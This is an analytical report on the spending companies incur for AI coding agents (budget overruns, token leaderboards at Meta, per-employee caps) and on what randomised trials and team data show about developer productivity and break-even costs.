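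Using up a year's budget in four months means spending at three times the planned rate. This could happen to a company with no unusual waste. If a company had set its 2026 budget by Anthropic's mid-2025 average of about $55 per developer per month, the same developers would use up the year's money in a little over three months at the later average of $200. Uber's overrun may therefore be due as much to its forecast as to its developers.

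### Token leaderboards at Meta and Amazon

Some companies encouraged staff to use as many tokens as possible, which became known as "tokenmaxxing". Huang and colleagues report that a Meta employee built a dashboard called "Claudeconomics" that ranked the 250 heaviest users. It showed that staff had used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and one person about 280 billion. Employees competed for titles such as "Token Legend" by leaving agents to do research for hours just to use up tokens. The dashboard closed two days after The Information, a technology news site, reported the figures.

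Landymore says that Amazon also had a leaderboard, that Meta considered AI use in performance reviews, and that both companies have since dropped their rankings. The article names no original source for these claims, so the evidence for Amazon's leaderboard is weaker than that for Meta's dashboard.

The cost of Meta's tokens is also uncertain. Huang and colleagues estimate that Meta was spending at least $50,000 a year per employee at list prices, based on 70 trillion tokens a month. They seem to have priced every token at $5 per million, the list price for Opus input that spring. At that rate, the tokens would cost $4.2 billion a year, or $50,000 each for 84,000 people, which is close to the size of Meta's workforce. At the average of $1.15 per million that Ramp's customers paid in March, the cost would be about $11,500 per employee, and the heaviest user's 280 billion tokens would have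 cost about $320,000.

Huang and colleagues conclude that press reports overstated the problem, and that Uber's and Meta's overruns came from poor incentives that they did not find elsewhere. But Gergely's interviews include two other companies with similar incentives. The fintech company rated developers on how well they used AI, and a healthcare company kept a monthly leaderboard to encourage its developers to spend more.

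### The $500 million month

The largest reported overrun has the weakest evidence. According to Ramp, an AI consultant told the news site Axios that a client had spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month after failing to limit employees' use. Ramp names neither the consultant nor the client, and Landymore qualifies the story with "reportedly".

A bill of $500 million for one month is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's revenue, which averaged $3.9 billion a month in the second quarter of 2026. One customer would have supplied about 13 percent of that month's revenue, or nearly a third if the month fell in the first quarter. Huang and colleagues estimate that Meta, with all its token use, supplied 3 to 5 percent. Such a bill is conceivable for one of Anthropic's largest customers, but not for an ordinary company that forgot to set a spending limit.

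The evidence for other cases varies. Landymore cites a March 2026 New York Times article about an employee who used more than $150,000 of tokens in a month, in the same range as Meta's heaviest user. Ramp repeats reports that ServiceNow, a business software company, had spent its full-year AI budget and that Microsoft had begun cancelling Claude Code licences.

### How common overruns are

These cases show that overruns happen and identify some causes, but they don't show what share of companies had one. Reporters look for the biggest bills. Gergely began the interviews after two engineers described the same worry about costs, and Huang and colleagues found many of their companies at an AI conference, where keen users are likely to be over-represented. A company that planned to spend very little can also overrun its budget with a bill that another would consider small.

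Among the biggest spenders in Ramp's payment data, AI costs jump by 50 percent or more in about one month out of four. A company in that group that set each month's budget 25 percent above the previous month's bill would overrun it at least that often. The median firm in Ramp's data spends about $16 per employee, so it has much less money at stake.

Individual limits seem to affect few people. Huang and colleagues found that most employees at many of the companies stayed far below theirs. They also sell a model that forecasts AI companies' revenue. In June, they predicted that OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales to developers would keep growing by the same amount each month. Anthropic's total revenue then rose by less in the third quarter than in the second, so growth fell short of that forecast.

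### How companies limit the cost

Most of the companies in *TokenBudgeting* set a monthly cap per employee, but the amounts vary widely. A large aerospace manufacturer allows $250, a pharmaceutical company $500, and Workday and Stripe about $2,000. Some companies treat the cap as guidance. For example, a cybersecurity company sets $800 for junior staff and $1,600 to $4,000 for senior staff, and alerts a manager when someone exceeds it instead of cutting off access.

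Low caps can stop work without reducing waste. Some heavy users at the aerospace manufacturer spent their $250 in four days, and developers at a finance company used up $100 in three to five working days. Employees whose companies have unlimited access to Microsoft's Copilot chatbot get around the limits by drafting their ideas there and saving metered tokens for Claude or Codex. Their companies still pay for the time this takes, but that cost doesn't appear on the AI bill.

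Changing the default model is less disruptive, since anyone can still choose the expensive one. A software company with about 2,000 staff told Gergely that this had cut its costs by 30 percent. If it moved from Opus 4.7 to Sonnet 4.6, whose list prices were 40 percent lower, about three quarters of its spending must have moved to the cheaper model. The travel company also made a cheaper model the default and kept Opus as an option.

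An online retailer with about 2,000 developers instead forbids any model below Opus 4.7 for coding, because a small error in live software can take hours to repair. A 40 percent saving on the 50-step session was worth about $1.20 at Opus 4.7's prices. If an error takes three hours to fix at $90 an hour, one extra error in about every 220 sessions cancels that saving.

Companies can also route parts of one task to both kinds of model. Anthropic's *A guide to cost visibility and control in Claude* describes an "advisor strategy", in which a smaller model does most of the work and calls a frontier model at important moments, such as a final check. Cursor offers teams a router that chooses a model for each request.

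Developers can save money without changing models by keeping conversations shorter. Anthropic says that unexpectedly high bills usually come from long, uncleared sessions or from leaving Opus as the default model. It advises developers to start a new session for each unrelated task and to filter material before the agent reads it. A script that passes on only the error lines of a 10,000-line log cuts the text from tens of thousands of tokens to hundreds.

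The 30 percent reduction is the only measured cost saving that Gergely's interviewees reported, and the company that achieved it did not say whether its developers finished as much work afterwards. The company says its policy is to report spending and results every month and adjust when they diverge, which would answer the question if it measured the results well. The healthcare company that encourages spending says the same team now supports more than ten times as much traffic as a year ago. Customers can notice this, but the company has no comparable team without the tools, and traffic can grow without much new code.

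One large US airline bases its limit on token spending on each project's expected revenue. It reserves part of that revenue for expenses, and tokens now come out of the same money as travel and contractors. This makes managers compare the cost of an agent with other ways to get the work done, though only for projects whose revenue they can predict.

### Gartner's forecast for 2028

In June 2026 the research firm Gartner forecast that coding agents would cost more than developers by 2028. Saran (2026), in the Computer Weekly article *Gartner*, describes this as a warning that costs may rise significantly if companies overuse the tools. The forecast therefore depends on how many tokens developers use and what those tokens cost, and both have changed since.

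At $90 an hour and 2,000 hours a year, a developer costs $15,000 a month. The average Claude Code user costs about $200 a month, so average spending would have to rise 75-fold to match the developer's cost. If it kept growing 3.6-fold a year, as it did between the summers of 2025 and 2026, it would reach about $4,300 at the end of 2028 and $15,000 a year later. Where a developer costs $2,000 a month, spending would match that cost in the spring of 2028 at the same growth rate.

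Price cuts have made that growth less likely. Ramp's customers paid about half as much per token in late October as in March, so reaching the same bill now takes about twice as many tokens. Engineering teams in Ramp's records also spent less in October than in the summer. Gartner's date looks too early for the average developer in a high-wage country.

The forecast is already close to true for the heaviest users. The fintech company's $500 a day comes to $10,500 a month, and one of its engineers told Gergely that the cost of employing these developers had in effect doubled. Their output would also have to double for the company to get the same value per dollar. The engineer thought productivity had risen, but that people could not review the code as fast as the agents wrote it.

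## Controlled experiments on developers' time and output

A tool that costs $200 or $1,500 a month per developer has to save time or produce extra work worth more than that. Randomised trials are the most reliable way to measure the saving. Researchers randomly choose which developers get the tool, or which tasks they may use it on, and compare the results with and without it. Results for AI coding tools vary widely. Developers finished 56 percent faster with AI in one trial, and their tasks took 19 percent longer in another.

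### Why chance has to decide

Comparing developers who use AI with developers who don't is misleading, because busy and keen people adopt new tools first. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied which Microsoft engineers took up Copilot CLI, a coding agent operated by typed commands. Engineers who had been opening at least two pull requests a week had 34 percent higher odds of trying it than those who had opened none. The odds were about three times as high where more than a quarter of an engineer's colleagues under the same senior manager already used it. Adopters would therefore merge more code than their colleagues even if the agent made no difference.

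The same bias affects other kinds of work. In Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), researchers who had chosen to use coding agents produced more research than those who had not, and an automated grader scored their work higher. Anthropic also recruited researchers who had not yet adopted an agent and gave Claude Code to 400 of them at random. Over six months, those 400 started 14 percent more empirical projects than the control group but did not submit or post more papers.

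### The early trials found gains

The first trials tested tools that suggest code or answer questions. Peng and co-authors asked developers to write a simple web server, and those with Copilot finished 56 percent faster. In Google's internal trial, engineers with AI finished their coding task 21 percent faster.

Cui and co-authors ran a much larger trial, with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports an average gain of 26 percent, mostly among junior developers. Senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing.

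Cui's output figure can be converted to time for comparison with Google's. Producing 26 percent more in the same hours means spending 21 percent less time on each piece of work (1 − 1 ÷ 1.26), which matches Google's result. The conversion holds only if the pieces of work stayed the same size. Developers with AI may split their work into more pull requests, which would raise the count without more work getting done. Murphy-Hill and colleagues also cite randomised field trials that found no significant change in merged pull requests.

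*Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) points out that all these trials tested tools that predate coding agents. The trials are therefore poor evidence about the agents that companies now spend most of their coding budgets on.

### METR's 2025 trial

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, ran the trial that found a slowdown. It paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on their own open-source projects (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects were ten years old and had more than a million lines of code.

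The trial ran in four steps:

1. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI.
2. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on that task.
3. The developer did the work and usually recorded the screen. When AI was available, most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, the leading models of early 2025.
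4. The developer reported the time spent, including any changes that reviewers asked for.

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI available and 110 without, and the average task took two hours. They defined each task before a coin flip decided whether AI would be available, so AI could not improve the result by splitting work into more pieces.

Tasks took 19 percent longer when developers could use AI. The confidence interval, the range of effects that fits the data reasonably well, runs from 2 to 39 percent longer. A plain comparison of average times gives 34 percent, but random assignment happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group, and the first estimate adjusts for that. The 19 percent figure measures the effect of having AI available, and developers didn't use it in about a sixth of the recorded tasks where they could.

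METR examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five: the developers expected too much of AI, they knew their code very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI's output was unreliable, and the models lacked the unwritten knowledge that long-time contributors have. Developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions and spent 9 percent of their time checking and cleaning up its output. They lost more time on the tasks they knew best. METR therefore warns against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might save a lot of time.

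METR's trial also had a small sample, only sixteen people. An outside reanalysis, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, estimates how different the result might have been with other developers and projects. One trial can't show this, so the reanalysis uses the typical variation between trials in databases of medical and economic research. On those assumptions, AI's average effect could be anywhere from cutting the time taken by 55 percent to nearly tripling it, and the probability of a slowdown is 66 to 79 percent. The trial is good evidence that AI slowed down these developers in early 2025, but much weaker evidence about developers in general.

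### Felt speed and measured speed

The developers in METR's trial took 19 percent longer with AI but did not notice the slowdown. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and after the trial they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Outside experts' forecasts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39 percent saving and machine-learning specialists 38 percent.

The developers' forecasts of how long a task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so they misjudged only the effect of AI. Screen recordings showed that with AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, reading the AI's output and doing nothing. Some said that working this way took less effort, so they may have thought they were working faster because the work felt easier.

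People report much larger gains from newer tools. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question. Speed can rise more than value because people take on less valuable jobs that AI makes quick. For example, a researcher might spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would have taken days without AI, even if the project hardly needs it.

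Even the value figures are probably too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could check the public output of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, so the survey may also over-represent enthusiasts.

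### METR's follow-up and the developers who refused

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with the same randomized design. In it, 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. By then, many open-source developers had switched to agents such as Claude Code and Codex. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the returning developers finished 18 percent faster when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent faster to 9 percent slower. The new developers finished 4 percent faster, with an interval from 15 percent faster to 9 percent slower.

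Both ranges include zero, but METR (2026) thinks the true gain is probably larger, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do a random half of their tasks without it. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One left out tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

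Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI halves the time on four of them but doesn't change the time on the rest. AI then saves four of the 20 hours, or 20 percent. If the developer submits only the other six tasks to the trial, the trial will measure no saving.

METR paid $50 an hour instead of $150, which probably also made developers more reluctant to give up AI. Some developers submitted tasks but never finished the ones randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of those. Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble saying how long each task had taken.

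The first trial had some of the same bias. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The 19 percent slowdown may therefore be too pessimistic as well.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* tries to correct for the developers and tasks missing from the second trial. It raises METR's overall estimate of the speedup from 6 percent to about 20 percent, but it uses assumptions that deliberately favor a large gain, and its author does not offer 20 percent as a best guess. METR notes that the speedup could have been much larger for some of the missing developers and tasks.

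Even if AI saved more time on the missing tasks, the employer's gain might not be as large as the time saved, because the developer who avoided 20-hour tasks might never have done them by hand. In *Task Substitution and Uplift* (May 2026), METR therefore separates the gain on the tasks people used to do, the gain on the tasks they do now, and the gain in value.

### What METR has published since

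After the second trial, METR looked for designs that would not require anyone to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which everyone worked on the same task, speeding up a model-training program, with a randomly assigned AI model. People with Claude Fable 5 took 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours, a 1.8-fold speedup.

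The pilot shows what a better model adds, whereas most earlier trials compared having AI with not having it, as *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) points out. That paper reports the opposite result for newer models, that higher-scoring ones did not get more work done, but its data did not come from a randomised trial. The pilot's task suited AI well because an agent can measure a program's running time after every change and keep trying. Everyday programming tasks rarely have such a clear score, so the benefit there could be smaller.

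METR has also estimated AI's effect inside Anthropic without a trial. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributes some 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Estimates of the pace range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on the method. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from the amount of code merged at Anthropic that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, but others at METR disagree with the assumptions.

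### Other trials of coding agents in 2026

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, gave 54 computer science students up to 50 minutes to build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. They randomly assigned each student either an agent that edited the code directly or a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. Both ran on GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. The students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the 15 requirements, but they understood less of their code. They scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about it, a difference researchers usually call large.

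The students then had 20 minutes to add features, such as a reset button, without the agent. Those who had used the agent did only slightly better, although they started from better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, the agent group did worse, but this comparison is less reliable because students who wrote good code with only the chatbot were probably stronger programmers.

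Anthropic's trial with social scientists measured the effect of two months of free access, and many people in both groups used AI. For data analysis, 42 percent of the researchers with free access used it, against 35 percent of the control group. The gaps for data cleaning and for checking results were 9 and 11 percentage points. The 14 percent rise in new projects is an average over everyone with access, so the effect on people who changed how they worked could be much larger. Because the gaps in use were small, the trial could also easily have missed a small effect on papers, and six months is a short time to finish one.

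### Why the results differ

The table sets the trials side by side. The ranges in brackets are confidence intervals.

| Trial | Participants | AI tool | Measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Company engineers | From before agents | Time on a coding task | 21% less |
| Cui and co-authors | 4,867 company developers | From before agents | Output | 26% more |
| METR, early 2025 | 16 open-source developers | Mostly Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet | Time per task | 19% more (2% to 39% more) |
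| METR, late 2025 | 10 developers from the first trial | Newer tools, including agents | Time per task | 18% less (38% less to 9% more) |
| METR, late 2025 | 47 new developers | Newer tools, including agents | Time per task | 4% less (15% less to 9% more) |
| METR, November 2026 | Users of two Claude models | Fable 5 instead of Opus 4.6 | Time to reach the same result | 45% less |
| Balepur and colleagues | 54 students | Agent instead of a limited chatbot | Speed and accuracy; understanding | Better; much worse |
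| Anthropic | 400 social scientists and a control group | Claude Code | Projects started; papers | 14% more; no increase |

The type of task explains part of the disagreement. Peng's web server was a small, self-contained exercise that resembles much of the code models learn from, whereas METR's developers worked in large, old projects with strict standards. Experience also matters. Junior developers gained the most in Cui's trial, while METR's experts, who knew their projects well, worked more slowly with AI. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, students with a weak background in web programming did as well as strong ones on the first task with an agent, but not with the chatbot.

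Newer models probably explain much of the change since early 2025. METR's estimate for its returning developers went from a slowdown to a speedup, and with later models a participant in the first trial found it much harder to believe that AI was slowing them down. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models have kept improving quickly since then. No trial in the table measures how much time the models of late 2026 save a professional developer compared with working without AI.

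Researchers also define productivity in many ways. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) found 187 different measures across the studies they reviewed, of which a typical study used about five. They conclude that AI can help, but that the evidence does not support a simple rule for every setting.

### How many hours a tool has to save

A tool pays for itself when:

hours saved × hourly cost of the developer > monthly bill + cost of added checking

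According to The Next Web's *The most AI-obsessed companies spend $7,500 per employee per month*, a US software engineer earns about $16,000 a month. That is about $92 an hour for a 40-hour week, or 173 hours a month. Before any added checking, these bills need the following savings:

| Monthly bill | Who pays it | Hours to save | Share of the month |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | The average Claude Code user's company | 2 | 1% |
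| $500 to $2,000 | Microsoft, for individual engineers on Claude Code | 5 to 22 | 3% to 13% |
| $1,500 | Uber, for an employee at its cap | 16 | 9% |
| $7,500 | Companies in Ramp's top 1 percent, per employee | 81 | 47% |

The trials measured only programming tasks, but developers also attend meetings, plan and answer questions. If a developer's programming tasks would take 100 hours a month without AI, each percentage point of time saved is worth one hour, or $92.

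| Result applied to 100 hours | Hours saved | Worth | Left after a $200 bill | Left after a $1,500 bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, early 2025 | −19 | −$1,748 | −$1,948 | −$3,248 |
| METR, late 2025, new developers | 4 | $368 | $168 | −$1,132 |
| METR, late 2025, returning developers | 18 | $1,656 | $1,456 | $156 |
| Google | 21 | $1,932 | $1,732 | $432 |

A $200 monthly bill pays for itself even at the small gain of METR's new developers. A $1,500 bill barely pays for itself at the larger gains, and the uncertainty is bigger than the margin. Across the confidence interval for METR's returning developers, the company could be anywhere from about $2,300 behind to $2,000 ahead each month.

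A $7,500 bill would require AI to save 81 of the 100 hours, cutting tasks to about a fifth of their usual time. Even the threefold speed that METR's survey respondents reported would save only 67 hours. For some of Ramp's top firms, though, part of the bill pays for tokens used in their own products.

METR's times include the developer's own checking and the changes made after review, but not the hours colleagues spend reviewing. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), which uses data from 718 firms rather than a randomised trial, found that agents lengthened reviews and that more changes needed revision. If colleagues spend three extra hours a month on one developer's code, the $1,500 tool has to save 19 hours instead of 16 to cover its cost, and METR's returning developers would not save enough.

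The time a company must save to cover its bill also depends on labor costs. US companies need to save somewhat less time than the table shows, because an hour of work costs them taxes and benefits as well as pay. If taxes and benefits add 30 percent to pay, a company covers a $1,500 bill by saving 12.5 hours. Where a developer costs $2,000 a month, it must save 17 hours to cover a $200 bill and 130 hours to cover a $1,500 bill.

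Developers say they value these tools highly. The median respondent in METR's survey said they would give up 29 percent of a month's salary to keep AI for that month. On a monthly salary of $16,000, that is about $4,600, or three times Uber's cap. METR considers this weak evidence because the question was hypothetical and some people named sums larger than their whole salary.

The break-even rule values a saved hour at the developer's hourly cost. The company pays the same salary either way, so it gains only if the developer spends that hour on useful work. The rule also leaves out the value of work that nobody would have done without AI. Anthropic's social scientists, for example, started more projects, and the value of those projects depends on how they turn out.

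METR's time figures also don't measure code quality. In its first trial, developers wrote 47 percent more lines of code per forecast hour when they could use AI, and someone has to maintain those lines. Some developers in the second trial said the quality of their finished work differed with and without AI. METR stopped counting time once a task was finished, so its figures exclude later repairs and any time a developer may need to relearn code that an agent wrote.

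## What data from working software teams show

Randomised trials measure how long single tasks take, while records from working teams cover months of real work and what happens to the code afterwards. However, access to the tools in these teams is not random, so researchers compare teams that adopted AI with similar teams that did not, or with the same teams before adoption. Nearly all of these studies find that teams write and merge more code with AI. Gains in released software are smaller, and several studies find longer reviews or code that is harder to maintain.

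### Companies that already used Cursor

Suproteem Sarkar, who teaches finance and applied AI at the University of Chicago, studied companies that were already using Cursor when it made its agent the default mode. Their merged changes rose 39 percent relative to the trend at companies without Cursor, according to Schulz in *The productivity impact of coding agents*, an article on Cursor's website. Developers reversed merged changes about as often as before, and the rate of bug fixes fell slightly. The average merged change stayed about the same size, so developers had not raised the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

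LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025) reports that the 39 percent gain comes from comparing 24 companies that had Cursor with only eight that did not. If one of those eight merged 40 percent fewer changes because of layoffs, for example, the group's average would fall by 5 percent, and a true gain of 32 percent would look like 39 percent. The 24 companies had also chosen Cursor before the agent was released, so they may have been more enthusiastic about AI than most.

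### Cursor in open-source projects

A Carnegie Mellon team tracked far more projects. He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that did not. They dated each adoption by the first Cursor settings file in the project's public history, then estimated the effect in three steps:

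1. For each adopter, they picked three projects in the same programming language that had been about as active in the preceding months.
2. From the projects and months without Cursor, they predicted how much code each adopter would have written without it.
3. They compared the prediction with what the adopter actually did.

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. If adopters go from 1,000 to 1,500 new lines of code a month while similar projects go from 1,000 to 1,200, the estimated effect is 25 percent (1,500 ÷ 1,200), not 50.

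Adopters added about 29 percent more lines of code on average. In the first month they added three to five times as many lines as predicted, but the gain was gone after two months. Warnings from a program that scans code for likely faults rose 30 percent, a score of how hard the code is to follow rose 42 percent, and both increases lasted. Larger codebases naturally have more of both, but after accounting for size, He and colleagues still found the code 9 percent more complex than in comparable projects.

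Complex code slows later work, but complexity rose too little to explain why the speed gain vanished so soon. By the researchers' estimate, complexity would have had to rise about threefold, or warnings about fivefold, to cancel the gain. They think many developers became frustrated and stopped using the tool. Projects whose developers continued to edit the Cursor settings kept some extra speed, but also built up more warnings and complexity than the rest.

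A settings file shows only that somebody tried Cursor, not how much the project used it. Some of the comparison projects probably used Copilot or ChatGPT, so the results measure Cursor's effect beyond that of those tools. Half of the adopting projects had three contributors or fewer, and volunteers can drop a tool more easily than employees whose company has paid for it. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) points out that the results may also not apply to newer agents that contribute whole features on their own.

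### From lines of code to released software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, using Microsoft's internal usage records to see when each adopted an AI tool. Their data run from 2022 to 2026 and cover tools that suggest code as the developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that carry out a task alone. They matched each new user with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many people who appear not to use AI today use it privately.

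| What the researchers counted | After adopting all three kinds of tool, for every 100 before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 1,730 |
| Files changed | 390 |
| Commits (saved sets of edits) | 280 |
| Pull requests | 250 |
| Projects worked on | 150 |
| Releases | 130 |

The table slightly exaggerates the drop from commits to releases. According to an MIT Sloan article, the researchers did not estimate how agents that work alone affect releases, because those agents cannot release software themselves. Without those agents, commits rose by 140 percent instead of 180, which is a fairer comparison with the 30 percent rise in releases.

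Demirer and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to people. Each stage combines what the previous stage produced with human effort, such as reviewing a change or deciding what to release. The researchers estimate how easily one can replace the other, a quantity economists call the elasticity of substitution, at 0.25. A value of zero would mean that extra code is useless without extra human effort. In a simplified version of their model, with one stage and equal weights, the output is:

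output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

Both inputs start at 1, and the exponent of −3 follows from the 0.25. If human effort stays the same, doubling the code raises output by 21 percent, and ten times the code raises it by 26 percent, which is the most that adding code alone can achieve.

The same researchers checked whether customers used the extra software. New apps became more common from mid-2025 on three of the four marketplaces they tracked, with little change on SourceForge, but use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. A growing share of new apps had almost no users. It is unclear from the data whether the additional apps were poor or customers had not yet discovered them. The data also leave out software that companies write for internal use, which can save money without appearing in an app store.

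### One company's order to double output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies a company that ordered its developers to double their output. Merged changes per person did not come close to doubling until April 2026, ten months later. The order made little difference. A developer's merged changes rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI and reached about 1.5 times the old level as they used it more.

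That comparison measures each developer against their own earlier record and removes changes that affected everyone in the same month. A 1.5-fold gain accounts for only part of a doubling, which would take a further gain of about a third. Better models that reached all developers at once could explain some of that further gain. Developers did not simply work longer or split their work into smaller pieces, but they chose when to start using AI and how heavily to use it, so the size of AI's own effect remains uncertain.

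Companies that sell AI tools or related services report gains in the same range. Atlassian's *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC* reports a 19 percent rise in merged changes in a study of 3,400 code repositories using its Rovo Dev agent. Larridin, which sells software for tracking AI spending, says a Microsoft study found a 24 percent rise, but warns customers against reading that as a 24 percent financial return.

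### Reports from companies that sell measurement

Jellyfish, Faros and DX sell software that tracks how engineering teams work, and they publish results from their customers' records. They benefit when managers worry that AI spending isn't paying off, because they market their products as a way to find out. Their samples are large, but their reports don't include a comparison group of similar teams without AI. DX stopped comparing users with non-users because more than 90 percent of developers now use AI.

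Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) covers 22,000 developers. Faros compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. Merged changes per developer rose 16 percent, the median time a change spent in review rose 441 percent, and incidents (failures in live software) per merged change rose 243 percent. AI use grew over the period, so the high-use quarters mostly came later. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of AI from the effect of anything else that changed, such as a reorganisation or a riskier product.

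The 243 percent rise in incidents per change also conflicts with other figures in the report. Faros finds that monthly incidents rose 58 percent. For both figures to hold in the same teams, those teams would have had to merge fewer than half as many changes as before, but developers merged more. The two figures may come from different teams, or some teams may have started with so few incidents that a few more produced a very large percentage increase. With steady staffing, 58 percent more incidents and 16 percent more changes would mean about 36 percent more incidents per change.

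DX's two reports look inconsistent too. Noda reports in *AI and engineering velocity* that merged changes rose 7.76 percent at more than 400 companies between November 2024 and February 2026, while AI use rose 65 percent. Reock reports in *State of AI Impact in Engineering* that changes per engineer per week rose 37 percent over four quarters, from 1.42 to 1.94. Reock's data run to June 2026 and include a strong spring. DX also weighted those changes by complexity, so the count could have risen because the average change became more complex.

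Over the same four quarters, the median organisation's AI spending rose 29-fold, from about $1,500 to $44,000 a quarter. That growth rate is a poor guide to the return because the starting amount was tiny. A hypothetical company with 100 engineers and those median figures would spend an additional $42,500 a quarter and make 676 additional changes, or about $63 per additional change.

### The cost of one more merged change

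The average number of tokens used per merged change can be far lower than the number used per additional change. If a developer uses 10 million tokens for ten changes one month and 100 million for 20 changes the next, the average rises from 1 million tokens per change to 5 million. But the additional 90 million tokens came with only ten additional changes, or 9 million tokens each, which is nine times the first month's average.

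Jellyfish's *Is “tokenmaxxing” cost effective?* (2026) covers 12,000 developers at 200 companies in the first quarter of 2026. Its token costs are based on Anthropic's list prices, which can differ from what the companies paid.

| | Lowest-spending fifth | Highest-spending fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per developer in the quarter | $3 | $1,822 |
| Merged changes per developer | 11 | 23 |
| Tokens per merged change | $0.27 | $79 |
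| Tokens per additional change | | $152 |
| Tokens and salary per merged change | $4,364 | $2,166 |

The bottom three rows are simple divisions. Jellyfish gives $0.28 and $89.32 per change, presumably because it averages differently. The developers who spent 27 cents per change wrote most of their code by hand, since $3 of tokens can't have produced much of 11 changes. Their salaries paid for that work, so 27 cents is not the price of an AI-written change.

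The last row adds a salary of $16,000 a month. Per merged change, the heavy users then cost their employers half as much as the light users, even though their tokens cost about 290 times as much. A company that judged its developers by token cost per change would therefore prefer the light users, who cost more overall. The comparison assumes that the two groups' changes are equally useful and take the same amount of other people's time.

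In another part of Jellyfish's data, the median developer uses 7 million tokens per change and the heaviest tenth of users use 69 million. Jellyfish summarizes this as ten times the tokens for twice the output, but the tenfold figure is per change. If heavy users also merge twice as many changes, they use about 20 times as many tokens in total, and each additional change takes about 131 million tokens. That is about $73 at the 56 cents per million tokens that Ramp's customers paid in late October.

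### Heavy users may have been ahead already

The $152 figure comes from comparing different people, so it may not be what a light user would pay for one more change. At Microsoft, engineers who already opened more pull requests were more likely to try an agent, and the same may be true of Jellyfish's heavy users. In DX's *AI-assisted engineering*, daily AI users merged 2.2 changes a week and monthly users merged 1.5, but some of that gap may have existed before they started using AI. If Jellyfish's heavy users would have merged 18 changes without their tokens, the tokens added five changes at $364 each.

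A similar problem affects comparisons between companies. Jellyfish plotted merged changes against token use at 324 companies and concluded that the first million tokens per user yields about 11 changes, while later millions yield almost none. But the first increase in its data is only 0.7 million tokens, a fifth of what the 50-step repair session used, and Jellyfish credits it with almost eight merged changes. That is too few tokens to produce that much code, unless Jellyfish's count leaves out re-read text. The companies with almost no AI use probably differed from the others in more than their tools.

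Studying the same developer over time removes lasting differences in skill, but not the effect of busy weeks, when a developer both uses more tokens and merges more changes. Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill tried to account for this with data on 16,223 engineers over 43 weeks, according to DX's *Five studies that are changing how I think about AI*. They compared each engineer's weeks with one another and adjusted for active coding time.

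Counting merged changes can also understate what heavy users achieve. Jellyfish suggests that some of their tokens go into prototypes and experiments, which help a team choose what to build but are never merged. It also suspects that groups of agents waste effort coordinating with one another.

### How each measure can rise without more useful work

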